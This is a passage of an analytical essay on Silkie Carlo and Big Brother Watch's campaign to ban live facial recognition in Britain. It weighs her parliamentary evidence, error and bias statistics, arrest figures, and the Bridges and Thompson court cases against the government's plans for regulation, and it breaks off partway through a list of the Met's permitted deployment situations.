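# Silkie Carlo's case for banning live facial recognition rather than regulating it

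## What Carlo wants prohibited

Silkie Carlo is a British civil liberties campaigner who directs Big Brother Watch, a London group that lobbies, investigates and goes to court over state and corporate surveillance. She wants Parliament to ban live facial recognition in public places, where cameras scan the face of everyone who passes and immediately check it against a list of wanted people. The British government intends to regulate it instead. Rebecca Vincent was Big Brother Watch's interim director in spring 2025, when she signed a joint letter that the American digital rights group EFF (2025) published. Carlo was back by that October, and she commented as director in Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026), on 30 November.

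### How a police deployment works

Before a deployment, officers choose the face images for a watchlist, which the system compares with the faces of passers-by. Besides fugitives, forces allow themselves to list victims of crime and people whom officers consider vulnerable. Carlo objected to this in a statement on Big Brother Watch's website when the government opened a consultation on the technology in December 2025. She had already told peers, in evidence printed in the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021), that the Metropolitan Police drew up a watchlist for a Remembrance Sunday deployment made up essentially of people with mental health problems, whom nobody wanted to arrest.

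Software turns each image on the watchlist into a face template, a string of numbers that describes the face. Officers then set up cameras, usually on a van, though the Metropolitan Police also piloted fixed ones in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. The software finds every face in the video, makes a template of it and compares it with those on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score at or above a threshold triggers an alert, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* explains. The force sets the threshold, and a lower one catches more of the people on the watchlist but also flags more strangers who look like them. British arguments about bias are largely about a threshold of 0.60. Big Brother Watch complained in its February 2026 response to the consultation that forces had used lower thresholds before and that no safeguard stopped them from doing so again.

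After an alert, an officer decides whether to stop the person. Supporters emphasise this step, and Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, cited it when he welcomed the government's plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The officer has to notice when an alert is false, meaning that the system has matched a passer-by to the wrong person on the watchlist. Forces say they immediately delete the template of anyone who triggers no alert. According to Big Brother Watch, photographs of people the system flags stay on it even when the police take no further action.

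Carlo objects to the comparison itself. To check for people on the watchlist, the system has to make a template of every passer-by's face, and almost none of them is on the list. She told the peers that it was a bit like a border check, except in real time and in a public space. Computer Weekly counted thirteen police forces that had used the technology by June 2026. Big Brother Watch added up the forces' own figures for 2025 and got about 7 million faces. Carlo called these 7 million innocent people, but the figures cannot support that because they count scans, and a commuter who passes the same van every week is counted each time.

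Carlo treats two other police uses of facial recognition differently from live use. Retrospective facial recognition compares a face from a stored image, such as CCTV footage, with a database after the event. In operator-initiated use, an officer points a handheld device at one person to check their identity on the spot. The Metropolitan Police gave this technology to 100 officers in a trial that Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised on 20 November. Both methods start with a particular face that an officer wants to identify, whereas live facial recognition scans everyone in view of the camera.

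### Ban, moratorium, statute, code

People in this debate confuse four policies, partly because campaigners and ministers use "stop" and "legislate" loosely. A ban is a law that forbids a use outright, with no plan to allow it later. A moratorium halts a use until stated conditions are met, usually the passing of new legislation. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked for one on live facial recognition in 2019. Putting a use on a statutory footing means passing an Act of Parliament that expressly permits it and sets its limits. A code of practice is official guidance on how to use a power. It is weaker than an Act and often carries no penalty for breach.

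The British government plans to combine the last two. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a specific law requiring police use to be proportionate and led by intelligence, a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force in extreme cases, and a legal code of practice for the police. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the formal response to the consultation, promises "specific powers" as well as obligations. In March 2021 the government had held that Britain already had a comprehensive legal framework, according to Computer Weekly's *Ban UK police use of facial-recognition, House of Lords told*. Ministers now accept the complaint that the existing law is a patchwork, but they want to regulate live facial recognition, whereas Carlo wants it banned.

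### "At all"

Carlo's evidence to a Lords committee on 12 October 2021 is the best guide to her own view, because Baroness Chakrabarti asked her whether any circumstances would make live or retrospective use acceptable. Chakrabarti, who had once worked with Carlo at the campaign group Liberty, understood Big Brother Watch to want both prohibited. Carlo called live use "one of the most disproportionate and extreme surveillance technologies" ever seen in Britain, and asked Parliament for an "immediate legislative ban" on its use by the authorities.

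Carlo then said that Parliament should act even if some people believed the technology had a future. She did not believe it did, and said those people would need to make the case for it. Taken alone, this could describe a moratorium with a heavy burden of proof rather than a permanent ban. The chair, Baroness Hamwee, asked whether Carlo meant that the technology should not be used at all, or not until it was regulated. Carlo answered that she could not imagine any overt use of live cameras in public that "could ever be compatible with the right to a private life".

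This is a strong claim about human rights law. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a state that interferes with it has to pass separate tests. The interference must be in accordance with the law, so the rules must be accessible and foreseeable and must guard against arbitrary use. It must also be proportionate, meaning justified by what it achieves. Chakrabarti had raised the first test that morning, and a well-drafted Act could meet it, so Carlo's view that no Act could ever make live use acceptable has to rest on proportionality. Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham who appeared beside her, did not go as far, supporting very stringent regulation "if not an outright ban".

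Carlo explained most of the limits of her position under questioning. Baroness Hallett, a former judge, raised grave crimes in which a surveillance camera had filmed the perpetrator. Carlo did not object to comparing an isolated image of a suspect with a proportionate database of custody photographs, provided that Parliament legislated for it. She called that "light years away" from scanning everyone on a street. She was worried about the newer retrospective software that forces were then buying, which could compare any kind of footage with potentially any database, and wanted a moratorium on it until controls were in place. She drew a comparison with DNA, saying that nobody would accept the state collecting everyone's all the time, but that a sample from a serious crime scene has an obvious use.

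Lord Ricketts, whose background was in national security, said that outright bans made him uncomfortable because exceptional cases arise. He cited the Salisbury poisoning of 2018, when investigators used camera footage to trace the suspects from their arrival at Gatwick Airport to Salisbury. Carlo replied that her evidence concerned overt use in public spaces and that national security raised different issues. She said the intelligence agencies might believe that they already had lawful powers under the Investigatory Powers Act. The ban she asked for in 2021 therefore covers overt live use by the authorities in public. She neither endorsed nor opposed covert use, so she left open whether exceptional national security cases could justify it.

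### Shops and other private users

In its consultation response, Big Brother Watch also asks for an explicit ban on mass facial recognition by organisations outside law enforcement, in any place open to the public and for any purpose. This would cover councils and landlords as well as retailers. It would also end arrangements like the one at the Trafford Centre shopping centre, where Greater Manchester Police secretly ran live facial recognition for six months in 2018.

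The main target is shops' use of live facial recognition. Facewatch, a British company, sells retailers a system that alerts staff when someone on a watchlist walks in. Staff can add people to the list without a police report or a conviction, and other Facewatch clients nearby can then turn those people away too. Big Brother Watch argues that data protection law already forbids this for petty theft, and blames the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, for failing to enforce it. The Commissioner did find in 2023 that Facewatch's policies breached the law, but imposed no penalty. If Big Brother Watch is right, a new Act would mostly spell out an existing prohibition. The government has chosen a separate legal code for businesses.

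Carlo's language about private systems is as harsh as anything she says about the police. In Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026), she called Facewatch's business "a pre-crime mass surveillance system". A week later, on Tesco's plan to use facial recognition in 3,000 shops, she said the technology should be "reserved for our police and intelligence agencies" and for the most serious and difficult crimes. This doesn't signal a softer position on live cameras, because Tesco's system is retrospective and she had already accepted a regulated forensic use of that kind in 2021.

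### A statute that forbids, or one that permits

Big Brother Watch, which Carlo directs, wants primary legislation to ban live facial recognition rather than regulate it. Police forces trace their power to use the technology to the common law, and no Act withholds it from them. If a court finds a force's policy unlawful, the force can write a better one. Haringey, Newham, Islington and South Oxfordshire councils have passed motions calling for bans, but these are symbolic. Only Parliament can impose a lasting national ban, so a ban would itself be legislation, as Carlo made clear in 2021.

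It is hard to tell what the group would accept in the statute. In its February 2026 response, it asks Parliament to "prohibit this technology entirely or adopt the EU AI Act as the floor". The EU's Act generally prohibits police from using live facial recognition but allows it for a short list of serious purposes, with prior authorisation. In the body of the response, the group puts the ban first and the European rules second, "at a minimum". The executive summary does not mention a total ban, and its first recommendation is a "broadly prohibitive approach" with strictly defined exceptions.

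Supporting the second option does not necessarily mean giving up the principle, since a campaigner can want a ban, expect to lose, and still prefer tight limits to the freedom police have now. But Big Brother Watch's response does more than rank outcomes. It describes indiscriminate mass surveillance as something that "can never be a proportionate interference with human rights", yet also states that confining searches, both live and retrospective, to serious offences "allows police reasonable use of the technology". These claims are hard to reconcile. A shorter watchlist changes whom the police are looking for, but the camera still scans everyone who walks past. If that scanning makes live use disproportionate, restricting it to murder suspects does not make it proportionate. If a grave enough threat can justify the scanning, then both Big Brother Watch's "never" and Carlo's "ever" were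 too strong.

Big Brother Watch moved further towards accepting regulation in June 2026, when it signed its *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* (2026) with Liberty, JUSTICE, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others. The signatories call their terms "pragmatic". They would prohibit live use except to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety or a terrorist attack, to find adults suspected of serious crimes, and to search for certain victims and high-risk missing people. They insist on putting the safeguards in the Act itself, because ministers can easily amend a code. The statement is conditional ("if a new framework is to establish conditions") and notes that many signatories regard the risks of facial recognition as unacceptable in many contexts. Still, it describes the permitted uses as "strictly necessary and proportionate", which Carlo's 2021 answer, taken literally,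 rules out for a live camera in a public street.

I would not pin this on Carlo personally: a coalition wrote the statement, and organisations signed it.

One of those organisations, the monitoring group Statewatch, had warned in its own consultation response against modelling British law on the EU Act. It considered the Act's safeguards vague at best and easy to get around at worst.

### Her wording since 2019

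Carlo has moved between "ban" and "moratorium" from early on. In a May 2019 essay for TIME, she wrote that San Francisco had made "the right choice" by banning police use of facial recognition that week. Two months later, in openDemocracy (2019), she again held up San Francisco as the example to follow, but she asked for an "urgent moratorium" that would "buy us some time". The 2021 evidence to the House of Lords takes a firmer position than either article.

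In October 2023, the signatories to a joint call asked for a "stop" to live facial recognition, a vaguer word than "ban". Big Brother Watch's *65 parliamentarians call for “immediate stop” to live facial recognition surveillance* explains that they openly held differing views, from worries about missing safeguards to incompatibility with human rights, and that a halt was what they could agree on. Carlo's own comment asked for scrutiny and a wider debate "before we introduce" the technology, which on its face is a moratorium.

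In July 2024 Big Brother Watch coordinated letters urging ministers to learn from European partners, as Statewatch's *UK* reported. In October 2025 Carlo asked for "an EU-style AI Act" or a digital bill of rights, with red lines, in evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). She was answering a question about AI in general, so this is weak evidence that she had changed her mind about live facial recognition. That December she wanted the police to stop their widespread use of the technology while the consultation ran.

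Carlo does not take back the answer she gave the Lords in any of these statements, but her organisation has changed what it asks for while a bill is in prospect. Its most recent demand on police use came in November 2026, when Jasleen Chaggar, its senior legal and policy officer, responded to the handheld trial by asking forces to start no more deployments at least until Parliament has legislated on "if, and how" they may use the technology. This amounts to a moratorium, though the word "if" leaves room for a ban.

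## The argument that no safeguards would be enough

Carlo told peers in 2021 that she could not imagine an overt use of live cameras in public that respected private life. A claim that broad needs an argument that holds however well the cameras work and whoever authorises them. She has never set one out step by step, but its parts are in her evidence to Parliament and in Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework*, the group's February 2026 response. Put together, they run like this:

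1. People do not have to identify themselves to the police unless the police suspect them of something.
2. Live facial recognition checks the identity of everyone who walks past, without suspicion.
3. Its speed and scale make this more intrusive.
4. It deters people from lawful protest and changes public life.
5. No rule about its use removes these features, so it can never be proportionate in a democracy.

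### Identity checks without suspicion

The starting principle is broadly right, but it is a default that Parliament can set aside within limits. Officers have no general power to make someone in the street give a name or explain what they are doing there. However, a constable can stop any driver and ask for a licence, and where a senior officer expects serious violence, police can search people for weapons without suspecting them individually. The Supreme Court upheld that search power in 2015. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), which dismissed Carlo's own challenge to the Metropolitan Police, one of the Supreme Court's reasons was that each authorisation covers a defined area for a limited time.

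It is harder to say whether a momentary scan counts as an identity check. The software does not identify passers-by who are not on the watchlist. When it finds no close enough match for a face, it blurs the face on the officers' screens and deletes the template. Carlo told LBC, a London radio station, in April 2026 that the technology "turns us into walking ID cards". Her description fits a system connected to the passport database better than one that looks for a few thousand wanted people.

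Deleting the data does not settle the objection, though. The courts accept that even the brief scan interferes with private life, because it extracts a unique measurement of the face, which taking an ordinary police photograph does not. Anyone the system flags may well face an identity check. Shaun Thompson, whom it confused with his brother near London Bridge in 2024, had to prove who he was. Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, argued in the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Live facial recognition* (2023) that an alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion, so officers depend on the person's voluntary cooperation.

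Stated more carefully, Carlo's premise is that police subject everyone to a biometric comparison without suspicion. That is true, but it may not be enough to justify a ban. Officers can also stand at a station with photographs of wanted people and look at every passing face. Big Brother Watch suggests "spotter cards" and super recognisers (people with an exceptional memory for faces) as less intrusive alternatives to handheld scanners. These methods also check everyone without suspicion. If they are acceptable, Carlo's objection has to rest on the biometric measurement or on the number of people measured.

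### The fingerprint comparison

In October 2025 Carlo asked the Joint Committee on Human Rights to imagine an officer at Westminster station taking a fingerprint from every person who came through, "just to check", and promising to throw it away afterwards. She argued that nobody would accept this, and that live facial recognition is more intrusive because it does the same thing quickly to enormous numbers of people.

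The comparison weakens the usual defence that police delete the data, since deletion would not make mass fingerprinting acceptable. But people would object to the Westminster scene partly because an officer would have to stop them and take hold of their hand. The law treats fingerprinting as a physical intrusion that needs its own statutory power, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal placed live facial recognition between keeping photographs and keeping fingerprints. A closer comparison would be a ticket barrier that read every passenger's prints as they went through. Many people would still dislike that, which suggests that Carlo has identified a problem besides the inconvenience of being stopped.

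The speed of live facial recognition makes the check less of a burden on each person, but it also removes the practical limit on how many people the police can check. Fingerprinting everyone at a station would take hundreds of officers and cause long queues. By contrast, the Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025, according to the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

The Court of Appeal considered the effect on a passer-by who is not on the list negligible, and held that it did not become weightier because many others shared it. That is a good answer if the harm is a sum of tiny individual harms, but a weaker one to the complaint that the state has gained a new power to search crowds, since no single passer-by suffers that harm. The judges in Carlo's case declined to speculate about what permanent camera systems might lead to. The Met plans to put fixed cameras in the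 West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

### Protest and public life

The evidence for a chilling effect, meaning that people avoid doing lawful things because they expect to be watched, is weak. Carlo told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee in 2021 that some people would not go to protests if they knew the cameras would be there. Her example was a man in south Wales with a spent conviction, whom police detained in a pub during a date after the system flagged him. His case shows how being on a watchlist can harm someone, but it isn't evidence that anyone stayed away from a protest.

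Big Brother Watch quotes the EU AI Act's statement that these systems may "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and indirectly dissuade people from assembling. The group's footnote cites an article of the Act, but the passage comes from a recital, part of the explanatory preamble. It records what lawmakers believed about these effects and includes no measurement of them.

Surveys offer slightly more direct evidence of whether live facial recognition deters people from attending events. In a 2019 survey of Londoners by the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the Mayor, 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events that used it. People often don't do what they tell pollsters they will, so the real figure could be much lower. A better test would compare turnout at similar events with and without the technology.

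The mechanism is still plausible. Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International, who gave evidence beside Carlo in 2025, distinguished between a camera that watches people anonymously and one that can identify them, and thought the second might affect whether someone attends a protest. But the strength of the effect must depend on where the cameras are. A law that kept them away from demonstrations would remove the most direct deterrent, leaving the vaguer unease of walking down a high street where faces are scanned.

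### Errors are a separate argument

None of the five premises is about errors. A system that made none would still scan everyone, and the strength of Carlo's case for a ban would not change. Yet she relied heavily on the technology's errors in 2021, when she told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that the Met had achieved eleven true matches in four or five years and that 93% of its matches had been false.

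The 93% is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of scanned faces that were wrongly flagged. If eleven true matches were 7% of the total, there were about 157 alerts, of which about 146 were false. Yeung said at the same hearing that the London trials had scanned 500,000 faces, which would mean the system wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 3,400, or 0.03%. The 93% is the relevant figure for an officer deciding whether to trust an alert, and the 0.03% for a pedestrian. The two rates can differ so much because hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist, so even a low error rate per face can produce more false alerts than true ones.

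Another of Carlo's figures from that hearing does not hold up. She said that "tens of millions of Britons" had undergone facial recognition scans, but put the Met's total at tens or hundreds of thousands. Big Brother Watch's own count for all police forces was about 7 million in 2025, when they used the technology far more. Police can't have scanned anywhere near tens of millions of people by 2021, so the claim could be true only if private systems had scanned a very large number.

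In the Met's latest annual figures, at most about 1% of alerts were false, compared with Carlo's 93%. The force scanned more than three million faces from September 2024 to September 2025 and recorded ten false alerts, or one in 300,000 faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counts 962 arrests over the same period, none of which followed a false alert. There must therefore have been at least 972 alerts, ten of them false.

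Other deployments have produced similar results. The fixed cameras in Croydon gave one false alert in 470,000 faces (Biometric Update, *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*), and Sussex Police had none in 180,000 (Biometric Update, *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*).

Carlo has accepted most of this. In October 2025 she said that the Met's algorithm had "got a lot better" and that she did not think accuracy was the central issue. This is consistent with her argument for a ban, but it means she can no longer rely on her most memorable statistic.

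### What the two big tests found

The Met gave two University of Essex researchers, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, access to the last six of its ten trial deployments, and they published their review in 2019. Of the 42 alerts they counted, officers dismissed 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, of whom 14 were wrongly matched and eight correctly matched. In these six trials, 81% of alerts did not lead to a confirmed match; Carlo's 93% covers a longer period. The review also casts doubt on the human check that police cite as a safeguard, since officers screened out many bad alerts but still stopped more wrong people than right ones. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. In her summary for the peers, Carlo put this a little more strongly, as "quite likely".

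Yeung objected to the design of the Met's trials. French and German police had used volunteers, but the Met had searched for real suspects, so nobody could tell how many wanted people had walked past unnoticed. Carlo mentioned at the same hearing that the Met had also run a test with its own officers, in which the software was less likely to recognise women correctly. Such a test has to count missed matches, so some data on them existed, but not for suspects.

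The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, dealt with this problem in a test it published in 2023. About 400 volunteers whose photographs were on the watchlist walked past the cameras during police deployments, so the laboratory could count misses as well as false alerts. At a match threshold of 0.60, the software found 89% of the volunteers. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, the expected rate of false alerts was one in 6,000 faces. Differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at 0.60, but at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 the software wrongly flagged Black people significantly more often.

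Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on the technology for the Met, told peers in 2023 that the force now knew how to operate it "in a non-biased way". Carlo replied two years later, telling the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it was not satisfactory to adjust the settings until discrimination fell below statistical significance. She has a point about significance, because a higher match threshold leaves so few false alerts to compare that a test can easily miss a real difference. But a higher threshold also reduces false alerts for people of every ethnicity, though it misses more of the people on the watchlist.

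The results from the street make the Met's confidence look premature. Eight of the ten false alerts in its annual figures involved Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but the significance depends on what share of the faces scanned belonged to Black people. If the share was a quarter, an unbiased system would produce eight or more out of ten about once in every 2,400 sets of ten false alerts. The result is unremarkable only if the share was close to half. Black people made up about 13.5% of London's population at the 2021 census, and a higher share in places such as Croydon. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, because the software can only confuse a passer-by with someone on it. The Met could resolve much of this uncertainty by estimating the ethnicity of the crowds it scans.

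Carlo also warned that with nationwide use, even a small error margin would affect tens of thousands of people. A national network might well make 60 million scans, which would produce 10,000 false alerts at the laboratory's expected rate. At the rate the Met reports, it would take three billion scans to produce that many.

### What the police get in return

When Baroness Chakrabarti asked about proportionality in 2021, Carlo said that you would have to look at "what the police have gained". That test favoured her then, because years of deployments had produced only eleven matches. It no longer clearly favours her, because the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* put the total at more than 2,100 arrests by April 2026.

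What police get for the money they spend on live facial recognition varies a lot from one deployment to another. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 and made no arrests directly from the technology.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 2022 | 144,000 | 8 | 18,000 | Yeung, to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee |
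| Met, 2025 | over 3.5 million | 1,010 | about 3,500 | South East Londoner |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 | SC Media |
| Rail trial | over 500,000 | none | – | Liang |

Carlo said in October 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of scans led to an identification and arrest. She was correct, and the Met's figure for the year was even lower, at about 0.03%. But this ratio would be tiny for any method that searches a crowd for a few people, and it doesn't measure how dangerous those people were.

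Baroness Hallett, the former judge, told Carlo in 2021 that any judgement of proportionality had to take grave crimes into account. But Hallett was asking about forensic searches, which Carlo could accept if they were regulated, so their exchange did not settle how much these crimes should count in favour of live cameras. Hallett also recalled that the Court of Appeal had found South Wales Police's use of the technology not disproportionate, while Carlo understood that the court had not ruled on this. Hallett was right, as the court had considered proportionality and rejected that part of the claim.

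According to the Metropolitan Police, more than a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. Others were for much less serious offences. Police made seven arrests one evening in Croydon in December 2023, including one on suspicion of rape and burglary, one for possession of drugs and one for missing court over a road traffic offence. Chiswick said that officers could not otherwise have found these people. That may be true of the woman whom the Croydon cameras caught after she had been wanted for more than 20 years, but it is unlikely to be true of everyone, and the arrest totals don't show how many people police could have found without the cameras.

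Baroness Shackleton asked Carlo how to account for people who commit no crime because they know the cameras are there. She acknowledged that nobody could have statistics on this. Carlo answered that the same knowledge would keep others away from protests, and that fugitives would avoid a van surrounded by signs and officers with leaflets. Many wanted people have since walked past the signs, which weakens Carlo's second point. Her first is fairer, because neither side has measured the deterrent effect it relies on.

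The Met now claims to have reduced crime. It said that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% during the six-month pilot compared with the same months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls by 21%, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial*. This is weak evidence that the cameras cut crime. The Met chose Croydon partly because its crime rate was high, and crime in places chosen for that reason tends to fall anyway. Officers were also on the ground with the cameras. And the force had used live facial recognition in Croydon before, so the comparison may well be between fixed cameras and vans. To separate the cameras' effect from everything else, the Met would need to compare Croydon with similar town centres without live facial recognition. It has also credited the technology with helping to bring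 London's murder rate to a record low, which is even harder to establish.

Lord Sewell raised a different objection with Carlo in 2025. He said London police already use profiling to look for the perpetrators of knife crime, and asked whether an accurate machine wouldn't be fairer than an officer's instinct. Carlo said it would be fantastic if technology improved policing, but then turned to the lack of regulation, the chilling effect and the scale, which did not really answer him. A better reply would have been that the software replaces instinct only at the moment of recognition. Officers still decide whom to put on the list and where to park the van, and in 2021 Carlo had complained about repeated deployments at the Notting Hill Carnival and in Newham. Sewell's argument would be strong if alerts led to fewer stops based on instinct, but neither offered evidence on whether they do.

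Public opinion seems to favour regulated use. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said in November 2026 that people "by and large" supported the technology but wanted assurances, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. She also said she would not expect police to use it over an unpaid parking fine. She was speaking after a consultation, which people chose whether to answer, so this isn't a measure of the whole public's views. But the Ethics Panel's older survey also found support, with 57% of Londoners calling police use acceptable and 83% supporting it for serious crime. Carlo can reply that rights exist to protect people from majorities, but it is harder to argue that scanning transforms public life if most of the people scanned don't mind.

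### Rare and tightly targeted use

Suppose Parliament allowed live facial recognition only when police had specific intelligence that a murder suspect would pass a certain place, and only for one afternoon, with no other face on the watchlist. The Met's policy already has a very similar category, alongside far broader ones. Carlo is right that no rule can stop the camera from scanning every passer-by. But it would scan a few thousand people rather than millions, and hardly anyone would skip a protest because of it. Proportionality is a question of degree, so the remaining interference doesn't by itself make the use disproportionate.

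Carlo could close this gap by holding that the state must never take biometric measurements from people it does not suspect, whatever it would gain. Most people would say something like this about collecting everyone's DNA. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International came close in 2025 when he called mass facial recognition "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights, although he was willing to consider whether some uses might fall short of mass surveillance. An absolute rule would fit poorly with Carlo's own test of what the police have gained. She and Thompson also did not argue for one in their High Court case, where they did not contend that the technology was unlawful in principle and raised no issue of proportionality.

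Carlo's stronger argument is her prediction that narrow use will not stay narrow. She told MPs and peers in 2025 that live facial recognition could "spiral out of control" and spread to other purposes "in the blink of an eye". Many people who share her worries think legislation can prevent this. Liberty's response to the Home Office consultation asks for a short list of permitted purposes in statute and independent authorisation. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) calls for an Act with general rules and safeguards, and secondary legislation for the detail. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, also believes a good framework can enable responsible use (*Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, 2026). None of them can cite a British statute that has already kept live facial recognition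 to narrow uses, because none exists. Meanwhile, the Met's scans rose from 144,000 in 2022 to more than 3.5 million in 2025.

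## Why she thinks codes and police policies are not enough

The existing rules on police use of live facial recognition are spread across several Acts, national guidance and each force's own policy. Carlo told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the law "has not meaningfully restricted" the technology. If she is right, that is a good reason to write better rules, but it supports a ban only if better rules would also fail.

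### The rules police work under

No Act mentions live facial recognition. Police forces rely on the common law, which is made by judges and gives police a general power to prevent and detect crime. The other rules limit how they use that power.

| Layer | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Police and other public bodies, but not shops | A court can declare the use unlawful and award damages |
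| Data protection law | Police and businesses | The Information Commissioner can order changes or impose a fine, and individuals can sue |
| Equality Act 2010 | Public bodies, which must consider whether their policies discriminate | A court can declare the policy unlawful |
| Surveillance Camera Code of Practice | Police and councils, which must "have regard" to it | No direct penalty, though a court can take the breach into account |
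| College of Policing guidance | Forces, which should follow it unless they have good reason not to | No direct penalty |
| Each force's own policy | That force's officers | Possible discipline, and a court can review an unjustified departure |

The Home Secretary issues the Surveillance Camera Code under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. A 2021 revision added a short passage on live facial recognition, telling chief constables to publish their own criteria for whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, moved a motion in the Lords regretting the revision. Carlo has made her objections to this way of regulating mainly in evidence to parliamentary committees.

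### Her objections

Carlo said in 2025 that even the police admit they are "making up their own policies" because they have no clear guidelines. This is somewhat overstated, since the College of Policing has had guidance on live facial recognition since 2022. But the national documents leave the most important choices to each force. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that he had noticed differences in practice between forces at deployments he observed.

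The second complaint is that forces define their limits so loosely that they exclude little. Big Brother Watch calls the policies "overly broad and permissive". One example is the Met's definition of a crime hotspot. William Page, who teaches law at Birmingham, explained on the legal blog Inforrm that the Met lays a grid of hexagons over London and scores each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top quarter for its Command Unit, one of the areas into which the Met divides the city. Because the ranking is relative, every Command Unit always has hotspots where the Met can deploy, however low its crime rate.

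Big Brother Watch goes further and says the definition covers "the vast majority of the city". The grid alone picks out only about a quarter of the hexagons, so other parts of the policy would have to cover the rest of that majority.

The third problem is enforcement. Big Brother Watch argues that nobody can rely on the Information Commissioner to step in after the event, and that forces often start pilots without proper authorisation and then keep the technology. Its example is Croydon, where the Met's fixed cameras looked set to stay before the six-month pilot had finished. By contrast, the ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports responsible police use and holds that data protection law "must remain central" to governing it. That law requires police to justify their use of biometric data, but the requirement will do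 little to restrain forces because the regulator seldom enforces it.

If regulators do not act, someone has to sue. Carlo told the Joint Committee that small organisations like hers feared becoming "the regulators of last resort", and described a pattern of slow and expensive court cases. She had two cases in mind, the first supported by Liberty and the second by her own organisation. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the statutory equality regulator, intervened in the second to argue that the Met's use of the technology was incompatible with human rights, but private claimants had to start both cases.

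### Bridges: the court that found against the police

Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over two deployments, one on a shopping street in December 2017 and one at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. He lost in the High Court in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for him on three of his five grounds.

The most important ground on which Bridges won was that the force's use of live facial recognition was not in accordance with the law. Its policy did not say clearly enough who could go on a watchlist or where officers could take the cameras. One category covered anyone about whom officers wanted intelligence, which could mean almost anybody who interested them. Bridges also won on data protection, because the force's impact assessment wrongly assumed that it was complying with the right to private life, and on equality law, because the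 force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. He lost on proportionality and on a technical point about data protection paperwork.

The judges did consider proportionality, weighing the benefits of the two deployments against their effect on Bridges, although Carlo wrongly believed in 2021 that they had not. She could have made the narrower point that they did not need to decide the question, since Bridges had already won on the first ground, and that they looked only at those two deployments. Their ruling is some authority against the view that live facial recognition is always disproportionate, but they did not decide that scanning millions of people a year is proportionate.

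The judgment helps Carlo less than its result suggests. The court accepted that a force's own published policy can supply the rules that human rights law requires. South Wales Police could therefore fix the main defect by writing a better policy, and it later resumed deployments. Other forces learned what a court would look for. Carlo objects to this arrangement, in which police write the rules that judges then use to assess them.

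### The stop at London Bridge

Shaun Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that supports young people in areas affected by violence. On 23 February 2024 he passed the Met's cameras near London Bridge, and the software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, and when he declined to give fingerprints they threatened to arrest him.

Carlo saw it happen. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* says officers also checked Thompson for scars and tattoos, though he had shown them several identity documents. It gives the length of the stop as over 20 minutes, while the group's *Met police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* gives it as almost 30. The Met later paid him a settlement.

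The officers who stopped Thompson kept trusting the alert even though he was in front of them with a passport. A tighter watchlist or a narrower choice of location might have spared him by chance, but neither would have addressed that mistake. A rule about how to end a mistaken stop would have helped him more, and Parliament or a police force could write one.

### What Thompson and Carlo argued

Thompson and Carlo began their challenge in May 2024, and the Met then reviewed its policy and adopted a new one that September. Big Brother Watch credits the case with this change, and reports that the Met's Commissioner accepted that parts of the old policy were not "clearly expressed". The new policy dropped broad watchlist categories for victims, people at risk of harm, and associates of others on the list. This is a real restriction, and the threat of a court case seems to have produced it, but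 the Met could restore those categories without asking Parliament.

Only the new policy was before the court, so the judges did not review the rules that were in force when officers stopped Thompson. According to the court's press summary, the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy allows live facial recognition in three situations:

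- at hotspots for crime or missing people
- in protective security operations, such as those for major events and critical infrastructure
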